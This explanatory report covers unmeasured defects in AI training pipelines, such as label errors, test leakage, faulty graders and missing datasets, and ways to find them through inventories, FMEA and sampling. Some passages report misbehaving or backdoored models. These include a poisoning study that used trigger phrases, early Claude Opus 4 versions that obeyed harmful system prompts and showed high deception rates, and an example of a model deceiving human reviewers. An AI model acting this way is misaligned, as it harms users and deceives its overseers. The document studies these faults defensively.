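# Unmeasured critical defects in AI training and data pipelines

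## What an unmeasured critical defect is

An unmeasured critical defect is a serious fault in the making of an AI system that its developers' routine measurements would not show. Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so they can be trusted only if that data and the pipeline that processes it have certain properties. For example, the labels must be correct, the test questions must not have leaked into the training set, and whatever scores the model's answers must accept good ones and reject bad ones. A property is *critical* if its absence would make the trained model, or people's judgement of it, seriously wrong. Developers measure some critical properties and assume the rest hold, and they have an unmeasured critical defect when one of the assumed properties is missing.

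An unmeasured critical defect is serious but gives no obvious sign that anything is wrong. Most faults meet only one of these conditions. Some crash the program or make the scores collapse, so somebody fixes them quickly. Others go unnoticed but do little harm, like a few thousand misspelled pages among billions.

### From raw data to a finished model

The developers of a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, start by collecting text, mostly from the public web. Filtering programs then remove duplicates, spam and material that the developers do not want or may not lawfully keep. People or other models label some of the data, for example by marking which of two replies is better.

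Pretraining comes next and uses most of the data. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and it learns to predict the next fragment of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The *training loss* measures how far off the predictions were. It should fall as the run goes on, and engineers watch it more closely than any other number.

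A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers fine-tune it on a smaller set of worked examples of the behaviour they want. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the *reward*. The grader may be a suite of software tests, a simple program or another model. A task, its starting state and its grader together make up an *environment*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* for signs of cheating. This works best if training never rewarded the model for how its reasoning looks, but some developers who thought they had hidden the reasoning from their graders later found that they had not. Finally, developers evaluate the model on questions it should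 not have seen before.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun once compared intelligence to a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the base, learning from labelled examples as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) extends the comparison to sourcing the ingredients and to tasting and selling the cake. The comparison suits defects fairly well, because a bad ingredient can't be removed once the cake is baked. But the real pipeline is messier than a recipe because its products are reused as ingredients. Models now write training examples, label data and grade other models.

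### Direct and indirect tests

A *direct test* measures the property itself. For example, if a hospital has biopsy results for a set of scans, an engineer can compare each label of "tumour" or "no tumour" with what the pathologist found. The biopsy result is the *ground truth*, the correct answer for that scan.

An *indirect test* checks something that would differ if the property were absent. Without biopsies, the engineer could ask two radiologists to label the same scans separately. If they often disagree, many of the labels must be wrong, because two conflicting labels cannot both be right. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because radiologists with the same training can make the same mistakes.

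Ordinary software testing relies heavily on direct tests, in which a tester checks that the program does what its specification requires. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains why this approach fails for components that learn. They have no complete specification, nobody knows the expected output for most inputs, and their behaviour depends on training data that testing never examines. Engineering teams respond with automatic gates that block a release if, for example, the data breaks its required format or the model's score on held-back examples drops. These gates are useful, but they mostly don't check whether the data is true. A format check can confirm that every "age" field holds a number, but not that the number is the person's actual age.

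### Why some properties escape direct measurement

Sometimes no ground truth exists. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of AI practitioners, a practitioner in India who worked on credit assessment described training data made up of insurers' past decisions to accept or deny claims. The practitioner thought that 10 to 15% of those decisions were wrong, but this figure is a guess, because two reviewers can reasonably disagree about a claim and nobody could go back and correct the historical record. Self-driving cars raise a similar difficulty. A car that learns from recordings of human drivers needs recordings of good driving, and a participant in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) said that somebody has to judge whether the human drove well.

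Other defects are too rare to find by chance. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a person who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Evaluation would probably miss the defect too, because the model behaves normally until somebody types the trigger. The number of documents needed hardly changed as the models and their datasets grew, although 13 billion weights is small by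 current standards and gibberish is a mild outcome.

Data can also lack the important cases. One participant in the study by Gopinath and colleagues worked with vehicle crash data. In the most severe crashes, the impact destroys the recording hardware, so a team can study 10,000 crashes and never see the kind that kills most people. A bigger sample from the same source would still leave those crashes out.

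Some faults become visible only in the behaviour of a later model. OpenAI's models gradually began to mention goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score an answer with creature words above an answer to the same problem without them. Nobody had intended this, and no evaluation or training metric revealed it. The habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting, and model outputs that contained it were included in the fine-tuning examples for later models. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit. Mentioning goblins in a metaphor is harmless, so this was hardly a critical defect, but flattery or hiding mistakes could spread the same way if a reward slightly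 favoured them.

Training data may also carry a defect that a person could not find by reading every line. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a second model on them. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect requires the two models to have the same or closely matched base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is, attributing it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

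Some defects go unmeasured because looking for them is illegal. Developers need to know that their training data contains no images of child sexual abuse and that their models will not produce any, but possessing or creating such images is a crime. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* reports that criminal liability kept UK developers from running any safety tests for this, and that the government set out to authorise certain testers. Companies can search data for known images by comparing digital fingerprints, called hashes. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data for its AI models and removed them before training. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society says that all 380,000 of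 Amazon's reports came from matches with a database of known material. The search would have missed any image that was not in the database.

Far more often, inspecting the data is legal but would take too much work. An engineer in the automotive industry told Gopinath and colleagues about lane markings that annotators had misplaced in laser scans of roads. Automatic checks could not catch the error, and people could not look at every scan. The engineer's team therefore trained a model on the annotations, ran it over all the data, and sent back any sequence with unusually high loss. This method finds many bad labels, but it can miss mistakes the annotators made consistently, because a model trained on their annotations tends to make the same mistakes.

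### Why developers assume the property is there

When teams cannot measure a property, they mostly act as though it holds instead of treating it as doubtful, and the way learning works encourages this.

A conventional program with a wrong line in it often crashes or prints nonsense, whereas a learning system adapts to the error. If 5% of the labels in a training set are wrong at random, their effects on the weights largely cancel out, while the correct labels keep moving the weights in the same direction. The loss still falls and the model still scores well. Consistent errors don't cancel out, so the model learns them as if they were true. If the evaluation questions came from the same labellers, the evaluation counts those errors as correct answers.

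Bugs in the training code can go unnoticed in the same way, as one did in the training of the open language model BLOOM. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes another in TRL, a widely used open-source library for reinforcement learning. One faulty line used an average over the whole sequence where the program should have computed a separate value for each fragment of text. The loss went down normally and the model appeared to improve, but the program computed wrong weight updates throughout every affected run. A contributor noticed the bug only when comparing the code with the specification of DeepSeek-V3, another developer's model.

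Bajaj defines this blindness with a function δ(*s*, *M*), where *s* is the state of a failing system and *M* is the set of measurements the team runs. δ is 1 if at least one measurement falls outside its normal range and 0 if none does. When δ is 0, the team cannot see the failure. The blindness is "incidental" if another measurement, using signals the team already has, would have raised δ to 1, and the remedy is to run that measurement. It is "structural" if no such measurement exists, and the team then needs a different kind of evidence. Bajaj classifies the TRL bug as structural, but it seems incidental, because the specification existed and a comparison with it exposed the error. The distinction is useful because teams that say a property "can't be tested" often mean that nobody has tested it.

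Dividing the work among teams makes the assumption even easier to make. Sambasivan (2021), in *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a summary of the interview study for a general audience, notes that data work can pass through collectors, annotators and developers, and often through database, legal and licensing teams as well. Each team can vouch for its own stage, but in the interviews by Gopinath and colleagues, no role was responsible for the chain connecting the stages, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct before anyone noticed it. Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, an interview study with fourteen practitioners in the EU, found that responsibilities were unclearly divided between technical and legal teams, and that data quality tended to get attention when an audit was coming. The team that receives a dataset assumes that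 the team that sent it has checked it, but the senders may well have checked something other than the property that matters to the next user.

### The data cascades study

Checking data also brings less prestige than building models. The main evidence for this is a 2021 study by Sambasivan and colleagues, all at Google. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 people who were building AI for fields such as health, farming, credit, road safety and wildlife conservation. Of these, 23 were in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers were looking for *data cascades*, chains of events in which a problem with data compounds and causes harm later. Of the people interviewed, 92% reported at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project.

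The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% reported, began when developers deployed a model in the physical world. For example, developers used clean images to train models that detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when specks of dust got onto the images. These cascades took up to two or three years to show. Another 43.4% described cascades that began when developers made decisions about data without knowing enough about the field. One team deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike, then learned from patrollers that its data was missing most of the actual attacks. Conflicting incentives between developers and the people who collected their data caused cascades reported by 32.1%, and poor documentation caused those reported by 20.8%.

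Hardly anyone had a measure of the data itself. Practitioners relied on accuracy and similar scores, which measure how well a model fits its dataset but not how well the dataset fits the world. They also had little reason to look harder, since publications about new models led to jobs and standing, clients wanted impressive demonstrations, and university courses taught with small, clean datasets. "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work," said a practitioner in Indian healthcare. The people who gathered the data often had even less reason to care. One community health worker had stopped bothering about data quality because the salary was the same either way.

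The percentages are weak evidence of how common cascades are. The 92% is the share of participants who recalled a cascade (49 people), not the share of AI projects that had one. The researchers found participants through professional networks, personal contacts and referrals, which is a sensible way to reach people with relevant experience but a poor way to estimate how common something is. They also defined a cascade broadly enough to cover both an abandoned project and some expensive rework, and asked directly about the effects of data problems. All of this could make the figure too high. It could also be too low, because nobody can report a cascade that has yet to surface, and people may keep quiet about failures that embarrass their employer. Wang and Groth worried about such reticence in their own interviews, so they used invented scenarios alongside questions about real work.

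Interviews are much better at showing how a failure unfolds. A detailed account of the poaching model shows that such a failure can happen and roughly in what order the events occur. The causes are less certain. Pandemic travel rules kept the researchers from watching anybody work, so the claim that low regard for data work causes cascades rests on what participants said about their own projects. The teams with the fewest cascades kept clear documentation, monitored incoming data and worked closely with experts in the field, but they may also have had more money and time.

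The sample also differs from the companies that now train the largest models. Of the 53 participants, 28 worked at startups, and the interviews took place before chatbots became a mass product. In 2026, Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations, some of which had mature engineering practices in safety-critical fields. These practitioners also described defects that passed from stage to stage until they were hard to trace. This makes it less likely that the older findings reflect only small teams with little money, though these are again practitioners' accounts of problems they happened to notice.

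## Listing what the pipeline takes for granted

People rarely check an assumption that nobody has written down, so a team needs a list of what it relies on to find unnoticed defects. To make this list, called an *assumption inventory*, the team records four things for each stage of the pipeline: a property that later work depends on, what would go wrong without it, which signal the team already collects would reveal its absence, and who is responsible for it.

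Each entry has to be specific enough that it could be shown to be false. For example, "At least 98% of the labels match our written definitions" is better than "The labels are good", and a team that tries to write it may discover that it has no written definitions. The signal should be something that people already look at, because a test detects nothing until someone runs it. The entries below are for an imagined language model developer, though several come from real cases.

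| Stage | Property relied on | If it is absent | Existing signal | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The data includes the rare cases that matter most | The model fails on them in use | None before release | Head of data collection |
| Collection | Documents come with the context a reader would need | The model learns fiction as fact | Odd remarks during testing | Pretraining data team |
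| Filtering | No illegal images remain | The developer holds illegal material and the model may learn to produce it | Matches with known images only | Legal and safety teams |
| Filtering | The test questions are not in the training data | Scores overstate the model's ability | None, since the scores just look good | Evaluation team |
| Labelling | The labels are correct | The model learns the errors | Disagreement, where two people label the same item | Labelling manager |
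| Pretraining | The code computes the intended weight updates | The model is worse than it should be | None if the loss still falls | Training engineers |
| Fine-tuning | The program loaded every planned dataset | The model lacks a behaviour | The number of examples loaded, if anyone compares it with the plan | Fine-tuning lead |
| Reinforcement learning | The grader rejects wrong answers | The model learns to give answers that only look right | None, since the reward rises either way | Author of the environment |

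Half of these rows have no signal, and the others have only partial signals. In a real inventory, the last column should hold one person's name, because members of a team can easily leave a problem to one another.

### A dataset that was not there

The fine-tuning row comes from Claude Opus 4, which the AI company Anthropic released in May 2025. The system card, a report published with the model, describes early versions that obeyed harmful instructions in the *system prompt*, the text a developer places at the start of a conversation. In a simulated environment, one version told to act as a dark-web shopping assistant tried to find a seller of weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts.

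Anthropic doubts that the omission was the only cause, and it had to make several other changes to training to fix the behaviour, so nobody knows how much of the behaviour the missing data caused. Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, tested an early version, found high rates of deception and advised against deploying it. Anthropic attributes most of that result to the same excessive obedience.

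The company found the gap because the behaviour was extreme and testers were looking at behaviour. A dataset with a subtler effect might have stayed missing. The training loss would have helped little, because a model can learn well from the examples it receives. Comparing the files the program loaded with those listed in the plan would have exposed the gap directly. Bajaj calls this kind of blindness incidental.

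The row about context comes from the same system card. Around 150,000 transcripts from an earlier Anthropic experiment on deceptive AI had entered the pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the fictional setting. An early version of the model then sometimes referred to Jones Foods, an invented chicken company, as if it were real. A person checking the transcripts against the published files would have found no errors. Anthropic concluded from some small experiments that the transcripts very probably had no broader effect on behaviour.

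### Ranking the entries

An inventory of a real pipeline can run to hundreds of lines, so a team has to choose where to start. Engineers in other fields rank possible failures using *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which the US military described in 1949 and Ford brought to the car industry in the 1970s. Barsalou (2022) explains the usual procedure in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. A team lists the ways each part or process step could fail, with the cause and effect of each failure. It then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, where a 10 for detection means existing checks would probably miss the failure. Multiplying the three ratings gives a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, and the team works down from the highest.

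*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to training on human feedback. In its example, the model becomes deceptive (the failure) because training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers (the cause), and the system then takes harmful actions to reach its goals (the effect). The example uses a common variant of the method that ranks failures only by severity and likelihood. This variant omits the rating for how hard a failure is to detect, which matters most for an inventory of unmeasured defects.

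Multiplying all three ratings creates a different problem, because a severe failure can score no higher than a less severe one. Barsalou compares a failure that threatens life but is easy to detect (severity 10, likelihood 6, detection 2) with one that customers would barely notice and checks would miss (2, 6, 10). Both score 120. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a similar result from a real analysis of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre. The top-ranked failure was coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which enlarges the treated volume. It scored 400 with a severity of 5, while overriding a failed dose check scored 360 with a severity of 9.

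The ratings are ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". The method also understates large differences. The detection scale in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) runs from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a failure goes undetected to more than 1 in 5, a 2,000-fold range, but because the ratings only run from 1 to 10, it changes the final score by a factor of ten at most.

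In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table called *action priority* (AIAG, 2019). The table gives most weight to severity, less to likelihood and least to detection. It is clearly an improvement, because it ranks Barsalou's life-threatening failure high and the barely noticeable one low. But it works badly for unmeasured defects. A failure with severity 8 and likelihood 1 gets a low priority whatever its detection rating, and a team may well rate a defect's likelihood as 1 because it has never seen the defect, even if existing checks would have missed it.

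The ratings are also subjective. In the radiotherapy study, the scorers differed by more than five points on at least one rating for 17 of the 34 failures. When they met to agree on final scores, they also removed two failures and added four. That discussion was probably more useful than the scores. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* collects hundreds of such scores from different hospitals but warns readers not to analyse them.

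A simpler ordering seems safer for the inventory. The team sorts the rows by severity, then puts those without any signal first, and writes "unknown" for likelihood unless somebody has checked. This still treats defects one at a time, a weakness it shares with FMEA. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes FMEA as unable to detect complex failures of a whole system.

### How a dataset's history predicts its defects

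A dataset's origin can give some evidence about likelihood. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. Since 2015 it has been the standard test of whether a model can recognise document types. The pages come from an archive that US litigation forced tobacco companies to make public. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an unusually thorough audit of the dataset.

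The auditors started with the labels. The dataset's creators had published no definitions of the categories, so the auditors wrote their own after looking through 16,000 pages. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels against these definitions. The project lead reviewed every label that a volunteer called wrong or uncertain, and a sample of those called right. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong: 5.2% of the pages fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted two or more. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, many of which were really memos.

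Part of that figure depends on how the auditors defined the categories, and another team might separate letters from memos differently. But the audit probably missed some errors, because the lead rechecked only a sample of the labels that volunteers had accepted.

To find test pages that also appeared in training, the auditors used an image model to pick the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared the visual details and text of each pair. They found a duplicate or near-duplicate in training for 35.2% of the test pages. On 1,472 pairs that they had judged by hand, the method made no false matches and found 82.9% of the true ones, so the real rate is probably higher. They counted two copies of the same form with different entries as near-duplicates. This makes sense when the task is to recognise the type of document, but a narrower definition would give a lower rate.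 A later section covers the tests needed for other kinds of leak.

The strangest defect was an identification code that the parties had stamped in the margins of nearly every page during the litigation. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on these codes alone, using features such as their position, format and numerical neighbours. It chose the right category out of 16 for 69% of the test pages, compared with about 6% for guessing. Among handwritten pages, 99.9% of the codes began with the digit 5. A model can therefore score well partly by learning how lawyers numbered their files, which is useless for any other document. The pages also contained 2,342 US Social Security numbers.

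Larson and Leach trace all of this to the archive's history. People tagged the documents for legal searches after the fact, which explains the poor labels. Companies reuse forms, and some pages entered the archive more than once. Lawyers number evidence, and personnel files contain personal data. An auditor who knew this history could have guessed where to look for these defects.

The link between a dataset's history and its defects is easier to see afterwards. Larson and Leach call the idea that provenance predicts defects a hypothesis supported by one case, and Larson had been studying this dataset since 2022. A stronger test would ask people to predict the defects of several datasets from their histories before anybody audited them. Until then, the history is an easy source of rows for the inventory. For each source, a team can ask why people made the data, what they added and what they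 left out, which would have been a useful question to ask about Anthropic's transcripts.

### A check that needs only two numbers

Anyone could have seen that the scores on RVL-CDIP were odd without spending two years on labelling. One model, LayoutLLM, reportedly agreed with 98.8% of the test labels. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and a model agrees with a share *a* of all labels, it must agree with wrong labels on at least *e* + *a* − 1 of the items. This minimum occurs when every label the model disagrees with is wrong. With 10.5% wrong labels, the minimum for LayoutLLM is 10.5 + 98.8 − 100 = 9.3%.

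The 10.5% covers the whole dataset, but the score comes only from the 40,000 test pages. Of those, 4,317 (10.8%) had a label error, which raises the minimum to 9.6%. However, 640 of the 4,317 fitted several categories, including the assigned one, so agreeing with their labels is not a mistake. Excluding them lowers the error rate to 9.2% and the minimum to 8.0%.

Another 2,511 pages fitted no category, so the model had no right answer to give. That leaves 1,166 pages where a different category was correct. LayoutLLM's predictions differed from only about 480 labels in total, so it must have given the wrong category on at least 686 of those pages. Its true error rate on the test is therefore at least 1.7%, higher than the 1.2% its score implies.

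The stamped codes partly explain why a model can match labels that the page contradicts. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the image models they had trained lost 11.6 to 18.3 points of accuracy on pages whose labels were ambiguous, were uncertain or fitted no category, but only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. A code shows roughly where a page sat in the archive, and the original labels followed that order.

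The check works for any benchmark with a known or estimated rate of wrong labels. The report later covers methods for estimating that rate without relabelling everything.

### Repairing all the defects together

Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on RVL-CDIP with the labels corrected and the codes erased, then tested them on correctly labelled pages without codes or detected duplicates. All 13 scored higher than before, by 0.9 to 2.9 points, even though the cleanup had removed their shortcuts. The best, LayoutLMv3, went from 94.8% to 96.5%.

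The defects had shifted the scores in opposite directions. Correcting only the labels raised accuracy by 2.7 to 4.5 points, removing only the duplicated test pages lowered it by 1.8 to 4.2, and removing only the codes lowered it by up to 1.0. A team that measured these effects separately and added them together would have underestimated the clean score by 1.2 to 1.8 points, mainly because wrong labels were more common among the pages without duplicates, so removing the duplicates also raised the share of wrong labels.

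The original scores were therefore close to the repaired ones, but the label errors did much more damage on documents from other sources. Larson and Leach had collected 1,002 such pages, most of them recent. On these, LayoutLMv3 scored 83.7% when trained on the original labels and 97.2% when trained on the corrected ones. Almost all of the gain came from handwritten pages, which models trained on the original labels had mostly put in other categories. No score on the original test would have revealed this, because its labels contained the same errors.

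The repair was incomplete because LayoutLMv3 and some of the other models had already seen the tobacco archive, including the test pages, in pretraining. The auditors did not measure how much this helped the models.

### What documentation catches

Much of this information could have come with the dataset. In a *datasheet*, the makers of a dataset record why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses suit it. A datasheet is useful mainly because it shows what information is missing. One for RVL-CDIP would have had a blank under "definitions of the categories", and a user could have asked why. Larson and Leach want the makers of any successor to publish its labelling rules, its error rate and how they measured it, and a list of any stamps or watermarks that the collection process added.

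A warning about data errors is easy to ignore if it doesn't include an error rate. RVL-CDIP's creators wrote in 2015 that the archive had "missing or erroneous tags" and that the categories were "not perfectly distinct". Of the 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 still tested document classification only on this dataset. Researchers had few alternatives, but they also couldn't tell from the warning whether 1% or 10% of the labels were wrong.

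A datasheet records only what a dataset's makers know or believe, so it can include their false assumptions. It also can't cover what users do with the data later. RVL-CDIP consists of images, so models that work with text need a separate program to read the pages. Larson and Leach found that switching between two such programs changed accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, far more than the differences between leading models. Of 23 papers that relied on such a program, none reported how well it read these pages.

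A datasheet would not have revealed Anthropic's missing dataset either, because even a perfect description of a file does not show that the training program loaded it. To show that, a developer needs a record of each run that lists the exact files and the number of examples the program used. Public descriptions are much less detailed. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on what they disclose, gives Anthropic the point for describing how it acquires data. The passage it quotes lists public web pages, data from third parties, paid contractors and consenting users, and data that Anthropic generated itself. That description could be accurate even if training had skipped a dataset.

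## How much a clean sample shows

When no existing signal would reveal a defect, the simplest remedy is to read a random sample of items. Finding nothing wrong in 100 randomly chosen training examples is strong evidence against a common defect but almost no evidence against a rare one.

If a share *p* of the items is defective, a random item is sound with probability 1 − *p*. Two random items are both sound with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* items are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one defect is whatever is left:

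1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When items are drawn at random from a collection much larger than the sample, and 8% of the collection has a defect, a sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including at least one defective item, because the chance of drawing none is 0.92³⁶, or about 0.05. If the defect is in 0.01% of items, the same 95% chance requires a sample of about 30,000 items.

Both rates come from Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which discusses cases where graders could see the model's chain of thought by mistake. It argues that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have exposed the fault that affected 8% of training episodes. The formula gives a 99.98% chance of this. The chance of exposing a fault in 0.01% of episodes with 100 inputs is only 1%, and the rarer of Anthropic's faults affected an even smaller share.

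The same calculation can be run backwards to find how high the defect rate could be without making a clean sample of *n* items surprising. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A clean sample of *n* items is therefore compatible with any defect rate up to roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. After a hundred clean examples, the defect rate could still be 3%, or 30,000 bad examples in a dataset of a million. A reader would have needed to check about 1.9 million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues.

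### When the reviewer misses defects

So far we have assumed that the reviewer recognises every defect. The share of real defects that a reviewer or test catches is its *sensitivity*, *s*. A reviewer checking a random item finds a defect with probability *sp*, so *sp* replaces *p* in the formula and the rule of three becomes 3/(*sn*). If the reviewer misses half the defects, checking the 36 items gives only a 77% chance of finding the defect that affects 8% of items.

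| Share of items with the defect | Items needed if the reviewer catches every defect | If the reviewer catches half | If the reviewer catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 74 | 373 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 | 299,572 |

Human reviewers normally miss about half of the defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of the defects in code and design documents on average. AI reviewers vary much more. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), one reading by an AI auditor caught only 10.7% of the faulty programs. These were hard cases, because they had all passed a set of visible tests. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 11 of the 12 models tested missed at most 3.5% of the bugs in circuit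 designs written as code. A published sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to how a reviewer will do on different material.

A team can measure a reviewer's sensitivity on its own material by planting faults and counting how many the reviewer finds, but the result is likely to be too high. On the same 42 circuit designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one is in code that a model wrote to look right. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) report in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* that software engineers made a similar complaint in the 1980s.

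False alarms are also a serious problem when defects are rare. Among 30,000 items with a 0.01% defect rate, about three are defective. A reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of sound items will raise around 1,500 false alarms, and somebody has to check them all to find the three defects. But some apparent false alarms turn out to be real defects. Dong's auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean reports of scientific results, and in eight of them it had correctly spotted a mistake Dong made when preparing the reports.

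If an inspection has zero sensitivity to a defect, no sample is large enough to find it. Redwood Research points out that whoever inspected the grader inputs would have had to know that visible reasoning counted as a fault to catch the problem. Someone checking only for wrong scores could have read every input and approved them all.

A reviewer may also lack access to the place where the defect shows. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far more data can make up for less access. They trained small networks to audit other models, and varied how many queries the auditing network could use and how much of the other model's internal activity it received. One task was to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than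 guessing, however many queries it had. In another task, detecting lies by language models, the auditor scored 0.92 with 100 replies and one layer of internal activity, and 0.90 with 3,000 replies and none, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

More queries helped when the auditor was estimating the average difference between a model's predictions for two groups of people. Access to the model's internals barely mattered, since this difference can be estimated from the predictions alone. An auditor should therefore ask whether the defect would be visible in a single item before calculating how many items to read.

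The lie detectors also show that a measured sensitivity can hold for only a narrow range of cases. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on average for the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 for other types. More data often slightly lowered their scores on other types, perhaps because the detectors had learned details specific to one type.

### Looking where defects are likely

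A team that samples at random mostly checks items that are probably fine. In *stratified sampling*, the team divides the collection into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It can sample some groups more heavily, such as those from a new supplier, and still estimate the overall defect rate by weighting each group's rate by the group's size. In *targeted sampling*, the team checks only items where defects seem likely or would do the most damage.

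Redwood Research suggests aiming some audits at the most influential parts of training. The rarer of Anthropic's two faults occurred mostly near the end of a training run, where even a small number of faulty episodes could have affected behaviour. If a run of a million episodes has 100 faulty ones, all in the last 10,000, the fault affects 0.01% of the run but 1% of those last episodes. A random sample of 299 from the last 10,000 is then about as likely to include a faulty episode as a random sample of 30,000 from the whole run. But if those 299 are clean, the team has learned nothing about the other 990,000 episodes.

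A rate found by targeted sampling applies only to the items targeted. Suppose a program flags 500 of 10,000 labels as suspicious, and a reviewer finds that 200 of them (40%) are wrong. To estimate the error rate for the whole set, the team must also sample the labels that the program passed. If 3 of 300 random unflagged labels are wrong, then about 95 of the 9,500 unflagged labels (1%) are wrong. That brings the total to roughly 295 wrong labels, just under 3% of the set. Quoting 40% as the rate for the whole set would overstate it more than thirteenfold. Counting only the 200 confirmed errors would miss about a third of the total. The estimate of 95 is rough, since 3 errors in 300 are compatible with anything from about 20 to 275 errors among the unflagged labels.

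*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the items that nobody reviews:

error rate among unreviewed items = π(1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*)

Here π is the error rate of the whole set, *R* is the share of all errors that fall among the reviewed items, and *b* is the share of items reviewed. In the example, π is 2.95%, *R* is 200/295 and *b* is 5%, which again gives 1%. Once π and *b* are fixed, *R* and the remaining error rate can each be calculated from the other, so a vendor who advertises them as separate successes is counting one result twice.

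Selection can also distort a reviewer's measured sensitivity. Mahmud collected the 22 designs that at least half of the 12 models had got wrong, and the models' average accuracy fell from 86% to 67% on these designs. The drop is partly due to how Mahmud chose them, and he warns against using the set to estimate how good these same models are.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two reviewers who check the same items separately can estimate how many defects neither of them saw. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from biology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, then make another catch and count how many are marked. If most are, the population is probably small. Software engineers began using the method for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

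Suppose reviewer A finds 40 defects and reviewer B finds 30, with 20 in common. B found 20 of A's 40, so B seems to catch about half of all defects. If B's 30 finds are half of the total, the total is 60. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ defects found and *m* in common, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different defects, so about 10 of the estimated 60 remain unseen. The statistician Chapman's version of the estimate is safer when the counts are small. It adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 59.5 here, and it works even when the reviewers found no defects in common.

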